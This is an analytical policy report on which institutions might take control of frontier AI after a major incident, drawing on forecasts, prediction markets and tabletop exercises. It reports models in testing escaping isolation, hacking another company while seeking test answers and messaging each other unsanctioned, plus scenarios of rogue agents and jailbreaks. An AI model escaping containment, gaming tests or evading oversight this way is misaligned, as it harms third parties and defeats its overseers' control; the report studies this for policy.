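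Other participants doubted that a consortium would work. Two thought the companies' rivalries would interfere, and two thought the current administration was not inclined to organize a large collaboration. Another worried that a consortium would be too complicated to set up if AIR-10 came soon. The 14% is also partly due to the definition, under which any project with two or more laboratories counts, including one that merges them into a single entity. The merger in *AI 2027* would probably qualify, even though OpenBrain gets its rivals' computing power.

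Officials are probably most reluctant to pick a winner when the companies are closely matched and they trust them about equally. An incident could end that equal trust. If investigators blame one developer, officials can exclude it without seeming to play favorites and still bring the others together in a consortium. If only one company's model looks safe, officials have a reason to back that company alone. The president does this in the AI Futures Project's scenario, when he sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

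The objections to the other forms were mostly about politics and capacity. Four participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. Three thought the political climate was against nationalization, and one added that employees might resign in protest. Two saw little point in compelling companies to build what they already want to build. But five thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. This reason had the most supporters in the workshop, and it concerns a foreign breakthrough rather than an attack or accident.

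Three participants cited national security, above all the prospect of China catching up, as a reason to expect government leadership in general. But four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. One participant also doubted that officials would notice AIR-10, because an ability to speed up research attracts little attention. Events in 2026 fit that last remark quite well, since a model's hacking skill led to the June executive order.

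### Military or civilian control

Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project succeeded, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about developing and deploying the system. The policy experts said 53% and the forecasters 40%.

Multiplying the two averages gives the overall chance of military or intelligence control:

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16

Averaged across experts and forecasters, the workshop's estimates imply about a 16% chance that the military or an intelligence agency controls the first AIR-10, an 18% chance that another part of the government does, and a 66% chance that no government project builds it. The experts' estimates alone imply a 21% chance of military or intelligence control, and the forecasters' imply 11%.

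Four participants favored the military because national security would be the main reason for a project. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget and bipartisan support. But one participant thought the government might worry about how a military project would look, and another noted that security rules could exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading companies. The Department of Energy also has more supercomputers than the Pentagon and long experience running laboratories with private partners.

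The other 54% covers any "different part" of the government outside the military and intelligence agencies, and the researchers' definition of the government includes the president. A project run by White House staff would fall into the same group as one run by the Department of Energy. The forecast doesn't distinguish presidential control from control by a regulator or civilian department, although these are very different outcomes.

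### What past technologies suggest

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, meaning sets of past cases that resemble the new one in some way. For each class, the researchers worked out how often a government-led project had produced the technology:

- Megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP: 78%
- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build: 63%
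- Dual-use technologies, with both beneficial and harmful applications: 57%
- General-purpose technologies, such as the computer: 40%
- Earlier AI breakthroughs: 23%

The starting estimate depends largely on the choice of reference class. Treating advanced AI as a vast construction project gives 78%, while treating it as the next AI model gives 23%. A tool that weighted all five classes equally gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The participants saw this tool but settled on 34%. They had some grounds for going lower, because private companies already lead the field and, as one participant observed, government-led technology projects have become rarer since the Cold War.

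The historical average for military control was 77%, far above the participants' 46%. The researchers calculated the 77% figure only after the workshop, so the participants could not respond to it.

All these cases concern who built a technology, and they contain little about who took over a technology after private companies had built it and it had caused harm. The responses to Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon are a better guide to that.

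### What the 34% leaves out

Participants did not have to assume an incident, so their 34% is an average over futures with and without one. Some of their remarks imply that these futures would differ a lot. One person thought a sudden disaster could make the government want to act quickly and decisively, which could lead to nationalization. Another replied that officials would probably know what was happening inside the companies and would not be caught off guard. That is reasonable for a technical breakthrough but less so for an attack, because officials can follow a company's research closely without knowing what hackers are planning.

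In normal times, the cost of frontier AI makes a government project less likely because Congress may refuse to pay for it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that after a major national security shock, the government might become willing to outspend private industry. The Pentagon's budget would then also make military control more likely.

The other omission is a government that takes over a finished model. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system after a company had built it and officials had seen its strategic importance. This would not count, because the government must also have had authority over the system's development. A law that made companies hand over copies of militarily important models would not count either. Nor would it count if a president received daily reports on a training run and could stop it, but the company then kept and deployed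 the model.

This matters a lot for incidents because most would involve a model that already exists. In the grid attack, officials might withdraw the model, seize its weights or move it to a classified network. Each step would transfer control without making the model the product of a government-led project. Nothing the government did to AI companies in 2026 would meet the workshop's definition of such a project either. The 34% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether the government would gain any important power after an incident, but it is more useful for judging whether officials would go on to run the development of the next system.

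### Working out the chance after an incident

A basic rule of probability links the overall forecast to a forecast that assumes an incident. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances with and without one:

P(project) = P(incident) × P(project if incident) + P(no incident) × P(project if no incident)

Suppose that the chance of a major AI incident before AIR-10 is 30%, and that the chance of a government-led project without an incident is 25%. Both figures are invented for illustration. Futures without an incident then contribute 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 to the total of 0.34. The other 0.165 has to come from futures with an incident, so the chance of a project after an incident is:

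(0.34 − 0.7 × 0.25) / 0.3 = 0.55

On these assumptions, an incident would raise the chance of a government-led project from 25% to 55%. If the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project stayed at 46%, the overall chance of that outcome after an incident would be about 25%. The 46% figure might well change, since a finding that a foreign government was behind the incident would favor the military.

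Other assumptions give very different results:

| Chance of a major incident | If the chance without an incident is 20% | If it is 25% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible | 70% |
| 20% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% | 55% | 43% |
| 50% | 48% | 43% | 38% |

Two cells are impossible because the formula gives more than 100%, so those assumptions contradict the 34% total. Rarer incidents have larger effects in the table because the total is fixed, and a rarer incident must change the probability more to account for the gap between the total and the chance without an incident. If the chance without an incident were also 34%, every row would give 34%, and incidents would make no difference.

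The 55% is also very sensitive to the overall forecast. With the original assumptions, an overall forecast of 17.5% would imply no chance of a project after an incident, and one of 47.5% would imply certainty. Both are well within the participants' average range of 11% to 61%. The calculation is a good check on consistency, although it can't show how much an incident matters. Someone who accepts the 34% and thinks the other two assumptions are about right has to believe that an incident would more than double the chance of a government-led project.

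### How likely an incident is

A large survey gives some support for the 30%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

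Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the chance that it happens at all gives about 31% by 2035 for the experts (0.62 × 0.5) and 35% for the superforecasters, and about 16% to 18% by 2031. These figures are rough, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the product. Still, they show that the date of AIR-10 matters, since arrival in 2031 would leave less time for an incident to happen first.

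The panel's events are not quite major AI incidents in the sense used here, because fifty deaths abroad might not force American leaders to decide anything, while a near miss with no deaths could. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by incidents involving military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was less likely, about as likely as transport accidents. These forecasts make the grid attack one of the more plausible examples, but an ordinary software error at a utility is also a strong candidate and would give officials less reason to call in the military.

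The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but it is a sign that progress has been relatively fast. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if progress by 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow.

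### Whether June 2026 met the panel's terms

In the same wave, experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

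Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not meet the question's terms because Anthropic had already released the models. This follows the question's wording, but it means a government can force a company to withdraw its best models worldwide without counting as having restricted a release.

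GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, and the institute said it would watch the case. The government restricted the initial release in practice by asking OpenAI to limit the launch, but OpenAI was agreeing to a request, and someone judging the forecast strictly could insist on an order. The 50% by 2030 is best read as a forecast of formal, compulsory limits before release, because a government had real influence over releases within weeks of the forecast.

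### An earlier workshop on warning shots

Forecasters can avoid the arithmetic above by directly estimating what governments would do after a warning shot. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, addressed this at a two-day workshop in spring 2023. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, with an average of five or six answering each question. They defined a "moderate catastrophe" as one or more disasters within 30 days that lead a head of state, or another senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, to express concern publicly. This is a low bar, because leaders express concern about many disasters without acting on them.

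The workshop was mainly about which policies would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, but one estimate is relevant to the dispersal of control. The chance that more than ten organizations would be at the front of AI development in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. An organization was at the front if it had done a training run with at least roughly a tenth of the computing power used for the most advanced system. Hardware policy could therefore affect how many parties control frontier AI, even if no government takes over a company.

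One group also wrote a story, set in 2026, about a misuse attack. Terrorists use a language model to hack email accounts and cameras and blackmail politicians in five countries with real and faked material. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. After Interpol discovers the scheme, the United States leads the world toward a treaty that bans very large training runs. The AI companies stay private, but governments control the chips through central tracking and remote shutdown.

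These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In the story, China is at least five years behind and signs the treaty partly to get access to chips. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, so the same offer would give China less reason to sign. Metaculus warned at the time that the numbers could easily change.

### Market prices on a takeover

Kalshi, a market where people bet real money on future events, offers a contract that pays out if the US government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. The contract's price implied a 37% chance on March 18, 2026 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, 2026), and a 40% chance by June, according to the prediction market analysis site Octagon AI (2026).

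That price is based on very little money. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each of which pays $1 if it wins, so the winners could collect at most $419 in total. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, for no known reason. People who think the price is wrong have little reason to correct it. Suppose a trader believes the true chance of a takeover is 20%. Betting against it costs 62 cents and has an expected payout of 80 cents in about three and a half years. That is a return of roughly 7.5% a year before fees, and the trader could lose the whole stake.

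Forecasters who were not betting money gave a lower figure for a similar event. In late 2025, the 82 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance before 2029 at 20%. Kalshi's deadline is a year later, but that explains only part of the gap, since at a constant yearly risk the extra year would raise 20% to about 26%. The rest could reflect the conflicts between Anthropic and the government in 2026, the different wording or the lack of trading on Metaculus.

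The highest estimate, a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" for at least one frontier company, has the weakest support. It comes from Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), which only three people had answered. The lowest estimate is a 13% chance that a government project develops "transformative AI", from an earlier Metaculus forecast that Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite.

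| Estimate | What has to happen | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, cited in the 2025 workshop report | A government project develops transformative AI | 13% | Not stated |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | The US takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025 | A US-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if it appears in the US by 2035 | 34% | 11 participants |
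| Kalshi, June 2026, from Octagon AI | The US takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | 419 contracts |
| Metaculus, question from 2024 | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 75% | 3 forecasters |

The workshop's 4% for nationalization and Kalshi's 40% are compatible because they refer to different events. The workshop's figure covers only a government takeover of the project about to produce the first AIR-10, while that project is under way. Kalshi counts any private AI company or project, so the takeover of a minor defense supplier might be enough. Even a large move in the Kalshi price would be weak evidence about who was likely to control the most capable models.

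### Why a stake is not control

Other markets let people bet on whether the government will buy shares in technology companies. By June, 51 traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, had exchanged about $2,000 on whether the government would take a stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026 (Struct, *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI*). Polymarket's 18 questions about federal stakes had together attracted $95,000 by July, including $40,000 on the defense company Anduril (Accrue, *Which companies will the US take a stake in*). FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated a 20% chance that the government would take a stake of any size in Anthropic by January 2027.

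These questions concern a policy the government already pursues. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the government held stakes in about 40 companies by October 2026, though no agency publishes an official list. OpenAI could join them by giving the government 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, July 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

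Polymarket's question would resolve as "yes" if the government took an ordinary 5% stake, since any direct shareholding counts. That stake would not let the government choose the directors, because the other shareholders could outvote it, and it would not give officials the model's weights or a right to stop a training run or block a release. The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline without owning any shares. The terms of a deal can matter more than its size, because a contract could attach a board seat or a veto to a small holding. Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) tracks the terms of every announced federal deal, so it is more useful for judging control than a market on whether a stake will exist.

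A stake could still affect what happens after an incident. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit when OpenAI did well, and rivals could reasonably doubt that it would treat them equally in an investigation. FutureSearch suggests that officials might seek a stake in Anthropic after a deal with OpenAI partly to avoid playing favorites. That is consistent with the government's $2 billion quantum-computing package from May 2026, in which it offered to take minority stakes in several competing firms at once.

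## Crisis exercises on who caused the attack

None of the forecasters had to say how their answer would change depending on who caused the incident. In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, began asking officials and policy analysts to work through that problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise in which people talk through a simulated crisis as decision-makers. The players had to advise the president on a deadly cyberattack before anyone knew who was behind it.

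### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security crises, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. The players represented the interests of their assigned posts but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them.

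Fifty people played across the four runs: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The mix varied a lot between runs, from three senior officials and eight staff in the fourth to one staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, in the third. RAND invited officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Justice Department or Homeland Security, which have leading roles in real cyber incidents, or any AI company.

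In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, someone attacks self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The players had intelligence reports but did not know who was responsible. They had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

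The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Responses that rule each other out

Players who suspected China said such an attack would be an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

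The players saw these options as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it for close technical help. Confusing China with a rogue AI would therefore be an especially damaging mistake, because the response to one would ruin the response to the other. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel between Washington and Beijing, set up before any crisis.

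They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was to blame:

- strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised;
- draw up plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Isolating a data center is a power over computing that officials could claim within hours, without waiting to learn who caused the attack. The players doubted that the government could use this power well, because they thought it had little ability to shut down selected systems and would depend on the companies that build and run them, some of which are abroad. When the players couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

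All four groups got the same answer in the second turn, and none learned that China or a terrorist organization was responsible. The players' views about those possible culprits therefore come from speculation in the first turn, not from a comparison between groups. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and analysts outnumbered people with government experience by about two to one. Girven, writing for RAND about the wider series of 52 runs and nine scenarios, says its purpose is preparedness rather than prediction. The clash between the responses doesn't depend much on the sample, because it follows from what each response requires of China. But the choices of fifty players can't establish how often real officials would choose each response.

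### From culprit to institution

The exercises recorded recommendations, not transfers of power. No player took over an AI company, and the White House was in charge from the start because the committee advised the president. This report therefore infers which institution would gain power, depending on who caused the attack, from the official rules about who leads.

Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker in a serious cyber incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support (Dark Reading, *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*). A presidential aide chairs the group that coordinates policy, under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*. According to a DHS fact sheet, no agency has all the authority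 or expertise needed to handle such an incident. The draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) still builds on the directive. Leadership is therefore split by task on the first day, and a finding about who caused the incident would make one task more important than the others or take the incident out of the cyber rules altogether.

If officials blame China and treat the attack as an act of war, the president acts as commander in chief and the Pentagon carries out the response. The NSA already decides which models the June 2026 order covers, so it would be well placed to ask for more authority. It would have reason to want custody of the weights so that China can't steal them, and to want guaranteed access to the best models for its own operations.

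A terrorist attack would strengthen law enforcement. A 2003 presidential directive makes the attorney general responsible for investigating terrorism, usually through the FBI, and the Homeland Security secretary responsible for coordinating the domestic response. These agencies would mostly need information about an AI company's users and the ability to block some of them. They would have much less need for the model's weights or authority over training, so the companies could stay in private hands with stricter duties.

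No rule establishes who would lead a fight against a rogue AI. Players in RAND's exercise wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent and discussed counterattacks as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would involve the military. But they also noted that most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and some proposed a rapid partnership with the AI laboratories. A rogue AI could therefore increase the influence of both the Pentagon and the developer's competitors, and the president would have to decide between them.

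Officials might also treat the same event as an industrial accident caused by a careless developer. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes the agencies that handle accidents in other industries. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with full access to flight records, and the Federal Aviation Administration then writes new rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both jobs for nuclear power plants. AI has no equivalent, and the closest was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed only three major investigations and could not compel companies to hand over information. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report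 proposes a full-time AI Security Review Board with subpoena power.

Without such a body, other officials could step in if an incident were found to be an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company during a test. A House subcommittee then asked for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

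The formal rules are only a rough guide here, because a president can ignore them. CISA would lead Homeland Security's help for victims, but Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency has been absent from the administration's public discussion of its new AI task force.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence for an official finding would be scattered among several parties:

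- AI companies have the prompts, the outputs and often the model's written reasoning, so they can tie an attack to a particular model and account.
- Cloud providers know who rented the machines and can see some of what those machines did.
- The owners of the attacked networks have the record of what the intruder did inside them.
- Intelligence agencies know the habits of foreign hackers and may have intercepted messages showing whether a government gave the order.

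Egan and colleagues expect AI companies and computing providers to be among the first to detect an incident. They also warn that it may be unclear whether AI was involved. The players at RAND recognized that the government would know little about a rogue AI's behavior unless network owners shared their information.

The July 2026 incident tested this in practice. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that on July 19 an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led it to discover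 that models under test had escaped their isolated environment. The models had been looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI connected them to the break-in the next day, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That delay was slightly longer than the gap between RAND's two turns.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The FBI declined to comment after OpenAI's announcement, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. The public therefore had to rely largely on what the two companies chose to publish. OpenAI later admitted that the incident had gone further than it first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did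 more than first thought*.

OpenAI's account was at least believable, because it was an admission of fault. A company that blames a foreign government for an attack carried out with its model has more to gain from being believed. In 2025, The Blaze reported, Anthropic said with high confidence that a "Chinese-sponsored group" had used its Claude model in an attack. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had little of the evidence needed to check. Intelligence agencies' claims are also hard to check, because much of their evidence is secret. If an agency and a company disagreed, the agency would have the advantage of briefing the president directly, and an intelligence director now leads the White House task force on AI.

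Officials still depend heavily on industry for basic facts. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, takes its leading examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting. Companies can also be wrong about their own systems. Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023. Egan and colleagues write that the explanation Microsoft published that September misidentified the cause, and that the Cyber Safety Review Board did not release its findings until April 2024.

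Officials could also disagree about which tools to use in an investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. If China had been the main suspect, American officials might have been reluctant to trust the analysis.

### Notice within 24 hours

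A reporting law would give the government some of this evidence earlier. Ortega, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, proposes a three-phase system. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates the emergency response. Once the danger has passed, the agency can demand logs and access to the model to find the cause, and can require all relevant developers to fix similar weaknesses.

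The deadline has precedents. Biology laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment, and nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is.

In Ortega's own example, which also involves the electricity grid, a developer finds that someone has bypassed its model's safeguards and used the model to write deceptive emails to grid employees. Six hours later, the developer calls the agency to report this, and the agency warns the grid operators and gives the police the attacker's internet addresses. Twenty days after the report, the agency examines the logs and the model's reasoning and identifies a new jailbreak. It then orders developers to test for the jailbreak before they release a model.

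Under this plan, the companies would keep ownership, the weights and most decisions about training, while the agency would gain investigative powers and some authority over safeguards. Ortega does not name the agency, although that choice matters a great deal for control. Whichever agency received the reports, whether an intelligence agency such as the NSA or a civilian regulator, would hear about every incident first and could shape the official account.

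No federal law required OpenAI to report the July incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026; IAPS, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). A 24-hour reporting rule might not have sped up the attribution much, because the 24 hours would start only when the developer discovered the incident, and OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. Earlier warnings would have helped more. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. If the rule had covered those events, the FBI might have had a suspect when Hugging Face called. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that are already public, so lawmakers would have to extend it to internal testing. It also doesn't specify how the rule would apply to open-weight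 models.

### An attack blamed on the wrong party

A different version of the January 2027 grid attack could involve no human hackers. On the first day, the utilities' records show an AI agent giving commands through servers that American intelligence associates with a Chinese hacking unit. On the second day, intelligence officials tell the president that China is probably responsible, and the president issues a series of orders. On the ninth day, an American developer looking into a routine security alert finds that a model it was testing had escaped, hijacked those servers and used them to reach the grid. The details are invented, but it is realistic for a model to attack through systems it has hijacked. In July, OpenAI's agents took over an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and used it as a base for further attacks.

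The orders from the first week would probably fare differently once officials accepted the new finding:

| Order | Reason while China is the suspect | Reason after the correction | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forces toward Taiwan | Deter a second attack | None | Reversed, unless China has responded in kind |
| Bar foreign nationals from frontier models | Keep out spies | Very weak | Lifted within weeks |
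| Take suspect data centers offline | Stop the attack | Remove the escaped model | Lifted center by center |
| Post NSA staff to guard model weights | Prevent theft | Prevent another escape | Kept |
| Require White House approval for releases | Keep strong models from China | Keep unsafe models from everyone | Kept |
| Give the Pentagon first claim on AI chips | Cyber defense and retaliation | Defense against rogue agents | Kept in part |
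| Give agencies access to usage logs | Find Chinese accounts | Find the cause | Kept |

Officials would tend to keep a power if the new finding gave them a fresh reason for it. In this example, most of the powers that survive are over AI companies, because the evidence that clears China also incriminates a developer. The companies would have lost some control even if everyone had known the truth on the first day, so the mistake mainly affects who gains it. An early finding that the incident was an accident would have favored a civilian investigator, but by the ninth day the NSA's staff have clearances, offices and a working routine inside the companies. A civilian replacement would need money from Congress and people it has not yet hired.

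There are reasons to expect more of the powers to go back. The companies are rich and could sue, and the disputed June ban on Anthropic's models did not last. Intelligence agencies that had nearly caused a war by mistake might also lose the president's trust, and Congress could use the scandal to move their new powers elsewhere. But the agencies would have a strong motive to resist the correction. They could argue, for example, that China had taken control of the model after it escaped, and a developer with incomplete logs might be unable to disprove this.

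Expiry dates on the orders would help more than a 24-hour reporting rule, which would not have prevented the first orders because the developer knew nothing until the ninth day. If each order lapsed after 30 days unless officials justified it again under the current finding about who caused the attack, the NSA would have to explain why an escaped American model was a reason to have an intelligence agency inside every AI company.

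## Misuse attacks compared with misalignment accidents

If investigators can establish what happened, the type of incident might predict who gains control. After a misuse attack, officials would ask how the attackers got access to the model. Their remedies would be secrecy, closer checks on users and stronger protection for the model's weights, which security agencies have the most experience with. After a misalignment accident there is no attacker to catch, so officials would look at the company that built and tested the model. That would strengthen the case for a regulator with a veto, a halt to development or a takeover of the company.

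A controlled test of this hypothesis would give similar groups of officials scenarios with the same death toll and change only the cause. Existing exercises differ in scenario, country and kind of player, so they can only show whether players' requests roughly follow the predicted pattern.

### An escaped virus

In ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts worked through a biological crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

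One of the players' main disagreements was whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. The choice matters a great deal for control because restricting models gives someone outside the companies authority over releases, whereas pursuing dangerous people is mostly a job for intelligence agencies and the police. The players' answers depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only added to them.

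Some of the players' proposals fit the hypothesis, such as more intelligence and counterintelligence work and monitoring of who was acquiring the technology. But their top priority was better surveillance for disease outbreaks, which is largely a job for public health agencies. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably not feasible. Players preferred medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with companies. If they were right about containment, guarding one company's weights would achieve much less than the hypothesis assumes.

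### Criminals and a state-backed model

Three exercises in Europe also began with misuse, but much of the discussion was about the model's developer. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

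That support made it hard for ministers to act against the company. They would have had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the political and economic damage from acting against a strategic asset. They also could not reliably test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's possibly biased account of its risks.

In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards. Some players had proposed restricting access to the first model, but the attackers could now use the open-weight one, which no government could withdraw.

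After the exercises, the officials wanted their own technical experts, thresholds agreed in advance for declaring a national crisis, and regular information from developers. They saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get that information. None of this required taking over the company. The exercises also expose a weakness in the national-champion outcome, because a government that has already chosen its champion has reasons to protect it after an incident, even if the champion's safeguards failed.

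### Crises in which nobody gets hurt

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is a useful comparison because it contains neither an attack nor an accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of it. Players first learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

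The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims and wanted a framework for working with the companies. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These requests resemble those from the European exercises, although this exercise involved no criminal misuse.

The biggest disagreements came from different beliefs about the stakes. Players who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage favored aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

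RAND also ran its Cyber Surprise scenario six times. In it, players face a sudden Chinese capability, so the shock is again a rival's advance. In related work on AI-enabled hacking, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises policymakers to establish a framework for decisions about such attacks. The advice covers how officials should decide and would suit the NSA, CISA or a White House task force equally well.

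### Support for a halt

The best support for the accident half of the hypothesis comes from Canada. On March 26, 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a full-day workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures they considered, all set in 2030:

- AI progress stalls, and the main danger is misuse. Governments promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses.
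- AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society depends on it too much. Governments manage the disruption and coordinate regulation.
- Two or more parties have superintelligence that they can control. Governments cooperate to avoid war.
- One party has the only controllable superintelligence. Governments cooperate to prevent a global tyranny.
- Nobody can control superintelligence. Governments cooperate to stop anyone from building it.

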